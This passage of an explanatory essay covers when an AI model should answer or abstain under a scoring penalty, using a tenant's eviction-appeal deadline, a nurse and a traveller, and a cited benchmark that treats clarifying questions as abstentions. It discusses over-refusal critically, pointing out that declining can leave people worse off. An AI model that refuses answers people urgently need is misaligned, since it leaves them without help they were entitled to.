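A tenant might ask late on a Friday how long they have to appeal an eviction order. If the model is 80% sure that the answer is ten days and λ = 9, it should ordinarily decline, because the threshold is 90%. But a tenant who gets no answer might put the matter off and miss the deadline. If the scoring deducts 3 points for declining because of that risk, the threshold falls to 60% and the model should answer.

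The same reasoning applies to a nurse who needs to know whether two drugs interact before the next dose is due, or a traveller who has minutes to decide whether to accept a replacement flight. In each case, waiting can also turn out badly. But if a pharmacist or an airline agent is available immediately, a referral does little harm and the ordinary threshold for answering is about right. A developer can't tell from the subject alone which situation a user is in.

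A model can often give its best guess and say how to check it, rather than answering without caveats or not answering at all. It could tell the tenant that the limit is probably ten days and that the court can confirm it. The tenant would then have a date to work towards and a reason to call.

Sometimes the most useful reply is a question. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed a drug at 5 mg per kilogram, and who asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. Their benchmark would count both "I don't know" and "How much does your dog weigh?" as abstentions, although only the second brings the owner closer to an answer.
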